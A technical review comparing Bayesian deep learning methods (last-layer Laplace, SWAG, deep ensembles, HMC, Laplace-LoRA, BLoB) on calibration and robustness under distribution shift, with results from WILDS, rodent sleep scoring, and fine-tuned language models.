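
Daxberger and colleagues had also tested last-layer Laplace on WILDS and got better results. Seligmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier group's use of networks that the WILDS developers had already trained. Laplace's performance on a natural shift thus seems to depend heavily on the network it starts from.

### Ensembles without an advantage

On the two text tasks, ensembles were no more accurate than single networks and generally no better calibrated. Seligmann and colleagues suspect fine-tuning is the reason. All the members start close to the same pretrained weights, so they probably end up in the same basin of the loss and make similar predictions.

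But ensembles did help on the fine-tuned image tasks, where the members also shared pretrained weights and only their last layers were initialized differently. Fine-tuning alone therefore can't fully explain the failure on text. Both text tasks used DistilBERT, a small language model, and the failure may be specific to it. SWAG was the least confident method on both text tasks, which made it underconfident on Amazon reviews.

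### A shift that came from batch normalisation

Some apparent failures under natural shift have little to do with the posterior. Seligmann and colleagues also tested the methods on Camelyon17, a WILDS task in which a network detects tumours in tissue slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Accuracy fell sharply on these slides, and results varied widely between training runs.

Batch normalisation caused most of the problem. Slides from the new hospital look different, so the statistics the network stored during training don't fit them. When Seligmann and colleagues computed the statistics from each batch of test images instead, the gap between familiar and new slides disappeared. They therefore left Camelyon17 out of their main comparison and used batch statistics for all their networks.

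This remedy requires a batch of images from the new site, so a clinic that processes one slide at a time couldn't use it in the same form. It also affects how SWAG should be tested, because SWAG's usual correction takes the statistics from training data and so doesn't adjust for a change of hospital.

### Sleep scoring across laboratories and species

*Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* moves the comparison from images to recordings of brain and muscle activity in rodents. The network labels every four-second window as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The researchers trained it on 169 day-long recordings from ordinary mice and tested it on 36 more, as well as on five shifted groups with 50 recordings in total:

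- mice with narcolepsy (28 recordings);
- ordinary mice from two other laboratories (4 and 6);
- mutant mice from another laboratory (4);
- rats from another laboratory (8).

Four of the groups combine several shifts. Their recordings come from other laboratories, use a different type of signal in one of the three input channels, and were scored independently by two people instead of one. The study therefore can't separate the effect of species from the effects of equipment or labelling habits.

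The researchers compared nine methods on two architectures, a convolutional network called U-Sleep and a recurrent network called CNN-GRU. The table shows the log predictive density, which is the average log probability assigned to the correct sleep stage. This is the NLL with its sign flipped, so higher is better.

| Method | U-Sleep, familiar | U-Sleep, shifted | CNN-GRU, familiar | CNN-GRU, shifted |
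|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network | −0.186 | −0.481 | −0.161 | −0.423 |
| Temperature scaling | −0.185 | −0.460 | −0.157 | −0.396 |
| Last-layer Laplace | −0.186 | −0.481 | −0.161 | −0.423 |
| SWA | −0.141 | −0.435 | −0.135 | −0.396 |
| SWAG | −0.138 | −0.376 | −0.137 | −0.361 |
| Deep ensemble | −0.142 | −0.299 | −0.141 | −0.347 |
| MultiSWAG | −0.133 | −0.311 | −0.136 | −0.352 |

The difference between SWA and SWAG again shows the effect of sampling alone. Sampling made almost no difference on familiar recordings, but on shifted ones it improved the log predictive density by 0.059 for U-Sleep and 0.035 for CNN-GRU. In SWAG's results on STL-10, sampling also helped mainly under shift.

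The deep ensemble had the best score on shifted recordings for both architectures. MultiSWAG had a better average rank across the individual groups, because a few poor results affect a mean more than a rank. Both methods used ten training runs, whereas SWAG needs only one.

The evidence from ECE is less favourable. For U-Sleep on shifted recordings, ECE fell from 7.7% with the MAP network to 5.5% with SWAG and 4.7% with the ensemble. For CNN-GRU, it was 7.1% with MAP, 7.0% with SWAG and 6.6% with the ensemble, so the methods barely changed the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The better log predictive density for CNN-GRU probably came mostly from fewer extreme mistakes. The U-Sleep figures are also uncertain, since the 95% interval for the MAP network's ECE was ±4.5 percentage points.

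### Why Laplace changed nothing

Last-layer Laplace matched the MAP network to every reported digit on both familiar and shifted recordings. The study doesn't explain why, but its choice of prior is a likely cause.

The researchers tried five strengths of weight decay, kept the one that gave the MAP network the best classification performance on validation data, and used the same prior for every Bayesian method. For U-Sleep, they chose a weight decay of 0.003 on the average loss. With about 3.5 million training labels, this corresponds to a prior precision of about 10,600, while the standard Laplace library starts from 1. The prior alone therefore limits the standard deviation of each last-layer weight to 0.0097, and the training data reduce it further.

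Such a narrow posterior can't noticeably change a prediction. If a feature vector has length 10, the standard deviation of each logit is at most 0.097. In a two-class problem with a logit of 2, averaging over that spread lowers confidence from 0.8808 to 0.8804.

Daxberger and colleagues note that tuning the prior variance for the posterior usually helps. The sleep researchers skipped this step for Laplace, although they tuned SWAG's learning rate, which sets the width of its posterior. Their study is a fair test of Laplace with an inherited prior, but it gives little evidence about a well-tuned version. A weaker prior might not have helped much, because millions of labels determine most last-layer directions precisely regardless of the prior.

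The small remaining disagreement still contained some information. For CNN-GRU, the mutual information between Laplace's samples separated familiar from shifted recordings with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the MAP network's entropy. For U-Sleep, mutual information did slightly worse than entropy (0.69 against 0.72). So at least for CNN-GRU, the posterior varied in useful directions but was too narrow to affect the probabilities.

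### Detecting problems and deferring to a person

The researchers also tested whether the uncertainty is useful. One test used the average entropy of a recording to tell shifted recordings from familiar ones. Another was selective prediction, in which a person takes over the windows where the network is least certain. They measured this by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate on the windows left to the network, averaged over every possible share of windows left to it. A lower AURC is better.

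| Method | AUROC, U-Sleep | AUROC, CNN-GRU | AURC, U-Sleep | AURC, CNN-GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP network or last-layer Laplace | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| SWA | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.049 | 0.064 |
| SWAG | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.026 | 0.048 |

SWAG detected shifted recordings much better than the MAP network, but nearly all of this gain came from averaging the weights, since SWA, which has no posterior, did about as well. Sampling from the posterior helped more with selective prediction, where SWAG beat SWA on both architectures. For U-Sleep, the ensemble's score was about half the MAP network's.

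Spindle, an older sleep-scoring system that combines a neural network with a model of how sleep stages follow one another, was the best at detecting unfamiliar recordings, with an AUROC of 0.88. But its log predictive density on shifted recordings was −0.676, worse than that of every method in the earlier table. A model can therefore detect unfamiliar recordings well and still give poor probabilities for their sleep stages.

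Two further tests were less encouraging. When uncertainty was used to detect windows with recording artefacts, the U-Sleep MAP network had an AUROC of 0.44, so it tended to be more certain about faulty signals than about clean ones. SWAG raised this only to 0.51, about chance, but it raised CNN-GRU's AUROC from 0.54 to 0.69. No method consistently improved the detection of windows on which the two human scorers disagreed, even when the researchers separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Such disagreement may come mostly from ambiguity in the signals, which a better posterior over the weights can't resolve.

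### Thin evidence for deep kernels

Neither the WILDS study nor the sleep study includes SV-DKL. The closest method is SNGP, which Seligmann and colleagues tested on WILDS.

SNGP did not clearly improve on the MAP network under natural shift. On PovertyMap, its signed error on shifted images was slightly better (−0.357 vs. −0.382), but its log-likelihood was slightly worse. On iWildCam, it was more overconfident than the MAP network (signed error of −0.160 vs. −0.140), though the intervals overlap.

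These results are weak evidence about SV-DKL, which trains differently and has no protection against feature collapse. SNGP did significantly better on the image classification tasks when Seligmann and colleagues reduced the Gaussian process's input to 128 or 256 features, so further tuning might change the comparison again.

### Rankings with 30 to 500 training examples

Natural shifts often occur in fields where labelled data are scarce, such as the study of rare diseases. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* examines how scarce data affect comparisons between methods. It covers only regression, and its test data come from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not test shift. It includes SWAG, deep ensembles and dropout, but not Laplace or deep kernels.

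Its main measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the predicted cumulative distribution $F$ with the true value $y$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[z \ge y]\bigr)^2\, dz .$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[z \ge y]$ is 1 when $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower CRPS is better, and for a prediction with no spread it equals the absolute error. CRPS is less sensitive than NLL to a single confident mistake. For example, if a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation 0.1 misses the true value by 1, its CRPS is 0.94 and its NLL is 48.6.

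The researchers generated 1,200 artificial examples with noise that varied with the input, and set aside 30% for testing. They drew 50 training sets of each size from the rest and trained every method on each one. The table shows the mean CRPS, with the standard deviation across training sets in brackets.

| Training examples | Dropout | Deep ensemble | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.240 (0.042) | 0.223 (0.029) | 1.399 (1.607) |
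| 50 | 0.192 (0.015) | 0.206 (0.017) | 1.287 (2.553) |
| 100 | 0.178 (0.011) | 0.194 (0.014) | 0.424 (0.362) |
| 200 | 0.161 (0.006) | 0.186 (0.009) | 0.190 (0.046) |
| 500 | 0.149 (0.004) | 0.170 (0.005) | 0.175 (0.010) |

SWAG was far worse than the other methods on the smallest training sets and nearly caught up with the ensemble at 500 examples. Stochastic gradient descent sometimes failed to converge on small sets, and the researchers left those runs out, so the SWAG scores for 30 and 50 examples are averages over only the runs that converged. A user who can't discard failed runs should expect worse scores. The standard deviations are larger than the means, so a few terrible runs probably dominate the averages.

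To judge whether a difference was real, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the 50 scores of each method. It gives the probability that one method has a lower average CRPS than another. For dropout against the deep ensemble, the answer changed with both the data set and the amount of data:

| Data set | Training examples | Probability that dropout is better |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 30 | 0.014 |
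| Artificial | 50 | 1.000 |
| Energy use of buildings | 50 | 1.000 |
| Energy use of buildings | 200 | 0.019 |
| Strength of concrete | 200 | 0.450 |

On the artificial data, the ranking reversed once and then stayed the same. On the energy data, dropout was ahead at 50 examples and the ensemble at 200. On the concrete data, the probability was still below 0.95 at 500 examples. No sample size made the comparison reliable on every data set.

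A new experiment could show a different winner even when the probability is 1.000. With 50 artificial examples, dropout's average lead over the ensemble was 0.014, but the two methods' scores varied between training sets by 0.015 and 0.017. If these variations are independent, dropout would win on a single new training set only about 73% of the time. The researchers therefore calculate the smallest average lead at which the same method would win a new experiment with 80% probability, about 0.019 here.

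The spread at 500 examples probably underestimates the spread for new data. The researchers drew every training set from the same 840 examples, so two sets of 500 share about 298 examples on average.

Seligmann and colleagues also tested small tabular data sets, including the energy data, with a gap in the training inputs. Average test log-likelihood in the gap was −7.7 for the MAP network, −7.0 for last-layer Laplace, −4.4 for the deep ensemble and −3.7 for SWAG. On ordinary splits of the same data, SWAG had the worst score of the four. The 95% intervals in the gap were as wide as ±7.6, so SWAG's move from worst to best is only suggestive. Foong and colleagues found that linearised Laplace over all the weights avoided severe failures in such gaps, but these results don't clearly show the same benefit for the last-layer version.

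## Do the methods work on fine-tuned language models?

The methods can work on fine-tuned language models, but not reliably. A Laplace posterior over a small set of added weights greatly reduced overconfidence in Llama2-7B, a 2023 model, while SWAG's gains were smaller and less consistent. In a 2026 benchmark on newer models, the same Laplace method sometimes gave much worse calibration than ordinary fine-tuning, and temperature scaling was often competitive with more complex methods.

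### Training a few million weights instead of seven billion

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this cheaper by keeping each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learning a correction from two thin matrices, together called an adapter:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

In Llama2-7B's attention layers, $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million weights. With a LoRA rank of 8, $A$ has 8 rows and 4,096 columns and $B$ has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, so the adapter has only 65,536 weights. All the adapters together have about 6 million. Applying SWAG only to the adapters, with 20 stored deviations, cuts its storage from roughly 600 gigabytes to half a gigabyte.

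Fine-tuning sets are often small, which encourages overconfidence. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama2-7B on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in batches of four. After 5,000 steps, the model had seen each of the 640 examples in Winogrande-small, a test of common sense, about 31 times. Repeating examples this often can keep raising a model's confidence after it gets the training answers right, as Guo and colleagues found for image classifiers. The model answered 67% of test questions correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 31%, so its average confidence was probably close to 99%.

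BoolQ has 9,427 examples, so the same number of training steps covers the dataset only about twice. The ECE on BoolQ was 4%. BoolQ questions may also be easier for the model, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference.

### Kronecker factors for the adapters

Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, treats $A$ and $B$ as separate linear layers and gives each a Kronecker-factored posterior. For each matrix, one Kronecker factor has 8 rows and the other has 4,096. Storing the large factor in full would take as much memory as $W_0$, which would defeat the purpose of LoRA.

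They therefore approximate the large factor as $UU^\top$, where $U$ has 4,096 rows but only about 10 columns. The algorithm never builds the full factor. It appends each new vector of activations or gradients to $U$ as an extra column, then uses a singular value decomposition to keep the 10 strongest directions. With $S$ for the small factor, the posterior precision is

$$S \otimes UU^\top + \lambda I.$$

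This adds the prior precision $\lambda$ exactly, without the damping that Ritter and colleagues used. Standard matrix identities mean that only a matrix with $8 \times 10 = 80$ rows has to be inverted.

For a given $\lambda$, dropping the weaker directions can only widen the posterior, because weights in those directions keep their prior variance even if the training data contain some information about them. Like other Kronecker-factored posteriors, this one ignores covariances between layers, which here include those between $A$ and $B$.

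To make predictions, Laplace-LoRA linearises the model, draws Monte Carlo samples of the answers' logits and averages their softmax probabilities. The model was fine-tuned without weight decay, so the network at the centre of the Laplace approximation isn't strictly the MAP network for the prior that the method adds afterwards, a mismatch that Immer and colleagues criticise.

### Laplace-LoRA on familiar questions

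The table shows results after 5,000 steps, with the prior precision tuned by marginal likelihood on the training data. "Last" means a posterior over the output layer's adapter only, and "all" means a posterior over every adapter.

| Task | Training examples | ECE, ordinary | ECE, last | ECE, all | NLL, ordinary | NLL, last | NLL, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande-small | 640 | 31.2% | 22.8% | 2.1% | 3.15 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
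| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 31.0% | 18.2% | 7.4% | 3.28 | 1.21 | 0.88 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,251 | 13.4% | 11.6% | 5.4% | 1.26 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Winogrande-medium | 2,558 | 23.0% | 22.6% | 7.4% | 1.51 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 16.1% | 15.8% | 6.4% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.1% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Laplace barely changed accuracy. On Winogrande-small, where each question has two options, the ordinary model had a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 3.15, far worse than the 0.69 from always giving each option 50% probability. Laplace over all adapters lowered the NLL to 0.60. A model that was right 67% of the time and always stated 67% confidence would score about 0.63, so most of the gain came from lowering confidence overall rather than from identifying doubtful answers.

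Temperature scaling can also lower confidence overall. To compare it with Laplace, Yang and colleagues held back 20% of the training data to tune both the temperature and the prior precision. Laplace over all adapters still had lower NLL than temperature scaling on all six tasks, though only by 0.01 to 0.05, and lower ECE on five.

When the width was tuned on held-back data instead of by marginal likelihood, the ECE of last-layer Laplace on Winogrande-medium fell from 22.6% to 3.8%. The ordinary model's ECE was similar in both set-ups (23.0% and 24.9%), so the last layer's poor results in the table came largely from setting the width by marginal likelihood. This weakens Yang and colleagues' case for a posterior over all the adapters.

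### Shifted questions

To test shift, they took the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and gave it questions from other sets without further training. The two ARC sets contain similar science questions. The other four sets cover specialist subjects from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The table shows the ECE with tuning on held-back data:

| Method | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Computer science | Engineering | Law | Health |
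|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.8% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 20.7% | 28.4% | 23.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2% | 6.3% | 9.4% | 16.4% | 16.1% | 22.7% | 17.4% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 5.4% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 15.7% | 15.3% |
| Laplace, all adapters | 3.5% | 3.1% | 5.5% | 14.5% | 12.8% | 23.9% | 17.6% |

Laplace over all adapters was the best calibrated on OpenBookQA and the two ARC sets. Last-layer Laplace did better on the specialist subjects. On law and health, Laplace over all adapters was no better than temperature scaling. The Laplace results on shifted questions have a reported standard deviation of zero, which suggests a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

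Even the better calibrated models gave poor probabilities on law. Their accuracy was about 37%, compared with 25% for random guessing, but they were so overconfident that their NLL was worse than the 1.39 from giving all four options equal probability. The lowest NLL was 1.49, from last-layer Laplace.

### Why Monte Carlo did better than the shortcuts

Yang and colleagues also compared ways of averaging the softmax when Laplace was applied to all adapters. Monte Carlo sampling with the full covariance between logits consistently had the highest accuracy and was among the best on NLL. The Laplace bridge was often the worst, and the probit approximation sometimes did poorly.

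They also tried Monte Carlo with the covariances between logits set to zero, and it sometimes did poorly as well. This version differs from the best one only in lacking those covariances, which suggests that their absence caused the poor results. Daxberger and colleagues had preferred probit, but for last-layer posteriors on small image datasets. In Laplace-LoRA, weights in early layers are uncertain too, and a change in them may raise or lower the logits of all the answers together. Probit lowers confidence too much in that case.

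### SWAG on the adapters

In *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) applied SWAG to the same base model, also with rank-8 adapters. They continued training at half the maximum learning rate of the original fine-tuning, fitted the SWAG Gaussian to the adapter weights and averaged the predictions of 15 sampled models. Their ensembles and MultiSWAG used five training runs.

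| Method | OpenBookQA, NLL | CommonsenseQA, NLL | ARC-Easy, NLL | ARC-Challenge, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Ensemble | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.08 |
| SWA | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 1.87 |
| SWAG | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.91 |

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) raised accuracy on all four tasks, by up to 6 percentage points, but made the model much more overconfident. SWAG, which samples around the averaged weights, removed much of that overconfidence. The difference between SWA and SWAG is therefore large, but SWAG improved only modestly on ordinary fine-tuning, and its NLL was worse on CommonsenseQA.

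Onal and colleagues describe MultiSWAG as competitive with Laplace-LoRA, but their comparison can't show which posterior is better. They copied the Laplace scores from the earlier paper, and the two groups' ordinary models were very different. On ARC-Challenge, the earlier group's model had an accuracy of 66% and an NLL of 3.28, compared with 58% and 1.14 for Onal and colleagues' model. The comparison is also uneven because Laplace-LoRA needs only one training run, while MultiSWAG needs several.

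Under shift, a single SWAG posterior made calibration worse. These are the ECEs of models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA:

| Method | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Law | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.9% | 10.9% | 15.2% | 11.4% |
| SWA | 19.6% | 27.8% | 33.1% | 35.3% |
| SWAG | 7.4% | 15.5% | 20.1% | 20.7% |
| MultiSWAG | 3.8% | 8.2% | 13.9% | 15.4% |

SWAG was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on all four sets, so the paper's claim of greater robustness holds for accuracy. But its confidence was less reliable on all four. Its entropy was also worse at separating shifted questions from familiar ones, with an AUROC of 0.72 on ARC-Easy compared with 0.78 for ordinary fine-tuning.

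The ensemble scored 0.94 on that test, which is hard to explain. Its accuracy, NLL and ECE on ARC-Easy were almost the same as the single model's, which suggests its members made very similar predictions. Averaging similar predictions should not improve detection so much.

### Gaussian processes on language models

Neither of these studies includes a deep kernel. *Large language models as uncertainty-calibrated optimizers for experimental discovery* (2025) builds one by placing a Gaussian process on features from a language model that reads descriptions of chemical experiments. It uses the model for Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next experiment to run. Success at that task would not show that the confidence of a classifier like SV-DKL is reliable on shifted questions.

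In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) instead model the adapter itself on a Gaussian process with inducing points. They report reductions in ECE of up to 84% on models with 7 to 30 billion weights. Their posterior is over the adapters, not over functions of the final features, so the paper doesn't test deep kernel learning either.

### Newer models and newer rivals

Later work often compares Laplace-LoRA with *BLoB* (2024), which gives every entry of $A$ an independent Gaussian and learns its mean and variance by variational inference during fine-tuning. TFB, from *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024), instead starts from a finished adapter and searches for the most noise that leaves performance on a reference data set almost unchanged. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) compares its own method with both Laplace-LoRA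 and BLoB. On Llama-2-7B, its method was more accurate than BLoB but had worse ECE and NLL.

The broadest recent comparison comes from Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*. They tested Laplace-LoRA on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, but did not include SWAG. The table shows the ECE on ARC-Challenge:

| Model size | Ordinary fine-tuning | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB |
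|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 36.3% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 20.0% | 6.4% | 18.3% | 7.2% |
| 4 billion | 10.0% | 2.6% | 31.9% | 3.1% |
| 8 billion | 7.9% | 2.8% | 42.9% | 3.0% |
| 14 billion | 5.7% | 1.9% | 45.7% | 3.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning became better calibrated as the models grew, while Laplace-LoRA became much worse. The largest Laplace-LoRA model was 90% accurate but had an ECE of 46%, which is too large for overconfidence to explain. Its confidence must have been far too low, probably averaging about 44%.

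One possible cause is that a training example adds almost no curvature once the model is nearly certain of its label, so if a large model is certain of almost all its training answers, its posterior stays nearly as wide as the prior. The benchmark also reused the original implementations' settings, which may not suit the newer models.

Laplace-LoRA helped in some tests. On Winogrande with the 4-billion-weight model, it had a lower NLL than temperature scaling at all four training-set sizes. On OpenBookQA, it improved on ordinary fine-tuning at every model size, but temperature scaling did better. Samplawski and colleagues call its performance inconsistent and consider BLoB, TFB and their own earlier method, ScalaBL, the most promising.

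In the newer benchmark, Laplace-LoRA also needed far more memory than the other methods. Yang and colleagues had reported an overhead of only 1–5%, but they measured memory while fine-tuning and fitting the posterior, whereas the benchmark measured it during prediction. The Jacobian required for linearised prediction may explain the difference.

Samplawski and colleagues also criticise the usual tests. On ARC-Challenge, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, so a Bayesian adapter there mostly recalibrates knowledge the model already had. When they increased the Winogrande training set from 160 to 10,234 examples, the differences between methods largely disappeared. The Bayesian methods were most useful when the base model had little prior knowledge of the task and training examples were few.

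In a test of shift, a vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about radiology images with added noise. Under the strongest noise, ordinary fine-tuning still gave low-entropy predictions when it was wrong, while Laplace-LoRA, BLoB, TFB and ScalaBL were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive. High entropy on wrong answers is a weak test, though, because a model that is unsure about everything also passes it.

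Large shifts are also difficult for newer methods. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports results for Llama3.1-8B fine-tuned on OpenBookQA with C-LoRA, another method that estimates uncertainty through adapters. The model's ECE was 6.5% on OpenBookQA and 5.6% and 7.1% on the ARC sets, but 26% on chemistry and 30% on physics.

### Multiple choice and free text

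The calibration results for Laplace-LoRA and SWAG all come from tasks where the model chooses among a few fixed answers. The model assigns a probability to each option, such as A, B, C or D, so this is ordinary classification, and confidence and ECE have their usual meaning.

Unlike a multiple-choice question, free text has no fixed list of options. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which depend on wording as well as content. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.98, the whole text has a probability of only 0.13, even if every statement in it is true and the alternatives just phrase the same facts differently. A text can also be mostly right but contain one wrong date. Measuring calibration would therefore require a confidence for each claim and a judgement of whether the claim is true, which the multiple-choice tests don't provide.

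## Does a more accurate posterior give more reliable predictions under shift?

KFAC-Laplace and SWAG only roughly approximate the posterior, but a more accurate approximation would not necessarily make their predictions more reliable under shift. When researchers drew much more accurate posterior samples for an image classifier, the averaged predictions were better than an ordinary network's on clean photographs but worse on strongly corrupted ones. Much of the problem comes from the prior, which determines the posterior wherever the training data contain no information.

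### An expensive reference

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from the posterior without assuming that it is Gaussian. It treats the weights as the position of a ball rolling over a landscape whose height is $L(w)$, minus the log posterior. Each iteration gives the ball a random momentum $r$, follows its motion in many small steps and proposes the end point as the next sample. The total energy is

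$$H(w, r) = L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert r \rVert^2 .$$

Exact motion would conserve this energy, but the small steps introduce errors. To correct for them, HMC accepts the proposal with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}}})$ and otherwise keeps the old weights. The samples then converge to the true posterior if the algorithm runs for long enough.

Each small step of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) needs the gradient over the whole training set. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues took 70,248 steps per sample for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. They ran three chains of 290 samples each and discarded the first 50 samples of each chain. This took as much computation as 60 million epochs of ordinary training, on 512 TPUs. They present HMC as a research tool, not a practical method.

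Even these samples may not represent the posterior exactly. The three chains agreed well on most predictions, but some weights clearly had different distributions across chains. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed the samples on corrupted images and found that accuracy differed between chains by up to 8% on some corruptions, noticeably more than within a chain.

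### Better on clean images, worse on corrupted ones

More accurate inference helped when there was no shift. On clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, averaging predictions over HMC samples gave higher accuracy and log-likelihood than every other method Izmailov and colleagues tried, including an ensemble of 50 networks. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was about the same as that of most other methods.

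On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC was the least robust of the five methods. At high severity, even a single ordinary network beat it. With the strongest pixelation, accuracy was 44% for HMC and 69% for the MAP network, although HMC was more than five percentage points more accurate on clean images. This 25-point gap is about three times the largest difference between chains, so poor convergence is unlikely to explain all of it.

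HMC was still useful for detecting unfamiliar images. Its confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, HMC scored 0.857 and the ensemble 0.853. A specialised detector based on the Mahalanobis distance did better on both, with 0.991 for house numbers and 0.882 for CIFAR-100.

### Weights that the training data never test

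Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain the poor accuracy using weights that have no effect on the training predictions. Their argument can be illustrated with a linear two-class classifier that has independent standard normal priors on its weights. Suppose 100 pixels are zero in every training image, as happens near the borders of MNIST images. The weights on these pixels are always multiplied by zero, so the labels contain no information about them and their posterior equals their prior. The MAP estimate sets them to zero, where the prior density is highest.

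Now suppose all 100 pixels become 1. In a classifier drawn from the posterior, they add 100 random weights to the logit, and the sum of these weights has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100} = 10$. In the MAP network, they add nothing. If the other pixels give a logit of 4, the MAP network's confidence remains 0.98, while the confidence averaged over the posterior falls to about 0.65.

The averaged prediction still favours the same class, because the noise is symmetric and is added directly to the logit. With a hidden ReLU unit, this is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the logit is $2\max(0, s) - 1$, where $s$ is the unit's input, and an image of the negative class gives $s = -2$. The MAP network's logit is −1, so it gives the positive class a probability of 0.27. When noise with standard deviation 10 is added to $s$, the unit is active in 42% of the sampled networks, and most of those are nearly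 certain of the positive class. The average probability rises to about 0.55, so the averaged prediction is wrong.

Pixels that are always zero are the simplest case. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any linear dependence in the training inputs. For example, suppose a network trains on grey photographs stored in colour format, so that the red and green values of each pixel are always equal. The data determine the sum of the two weights for that pixel but not their difference. The posterior leaves the difference random, while the MAP network makes the two weights equal. A colour photograph then adds noise to the sampled networks' predictions but not to the MAP network's. Convolutional layers have the same weakness if the dependence holds within every small image patch.

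The experiments support this explanation. In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the HMC weights followed the prior almost exactly along directions in which the images barely vary, while the MAP weights were close to zero there. Adding noise along the 50 directions of lowest variance hurt the HMC average but hardly affected the MAP network. The two were about equally robust when noise was added along the 50 directions of highest variance.

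HMC did comparatively well on shifted, rotated, sheared and rescaled digits, and badly on noisy ones. Noise is likely to break linear dependencies between pixels, while shifting or rotating an image mostly preserves them. On fog and brightness changes, one version of HMC was no more accurate than random guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90%. But on the nine classes that CIFAR-10 shares with STL-10, HMC was more accurate than the MAP network, though much less accurate than the ensemble.

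These tests mostly report accuracy, so they don't directly show how calibration changed. In the linear example, the fall in confidence to 0.65 is harmful if the lit pixels are only dust on the lens, which the MAP network was right to ignore, but reasonable if they indicate a kind of image the classifier has never seen.

### Changing the prior instead of the inference

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior called EmpCov, which gives little variance to the untested directions. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs. The prior for the weights from the inputs to each first-layer unit is

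$$\mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. A pixel that never varies contributes nothing to $\Sigma$, so its weight has variance $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the 100 pixels would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 10. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

The EmpCov prior made HMC much more robust on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and competitive with deep ensembles. The inference method was unchanged, so this is good evidence that the original prior caused much of the failure. However, HMC still did worse than the MAP network when the contrast of CIFAR-10 images changed. A convolutional network on MNIST improved little until the researchers also constrained the sum of its first-layer weights. EmpCov applies only to the first layer, although a hidden unit that is always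 zero in training creates the same problem in later layers.

Another possible remedy is to narrow the whole posterior by raising its density to the power $1/T$, with $T$ below 1. At $T = 0.01$, the standard deviation of a weight that the training data don't constrain falls to a tenth of its prior value. In the earlier HMC study, lowering $T$ made the 20-layer network significantly more robust to noise. In the later study, which used smaller networks, $T = 0.01$ helped under some kinds of noise but hurt under brightness changes and stripes, and there was no significant improvement on average. Making the posterior less accurate can therefore improve predictions under some shifts, but not all.

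### What this implies for Laplace and SWAG

How much this affects an approximate method depends on the variance it gives the untested weights. The table applies the argument to pixels that were always zero in training, assuming weight decay and a fully connected first layer.

| Method | Untested first-layer weights | Expected effect when the pixels light up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Random, as in the prior | Noise in every sampled network, and lower accuracy | Tested |
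| Deep ensemble | Near zero in every network | Little | Tested |
| SWAG | Near zero, with little variance | Little | Argued from how SWAG works |
| KFAC-Laplace, sampled networks | Variance $1/\lambda$ | Similar to HMC with the same prior | Inferred |
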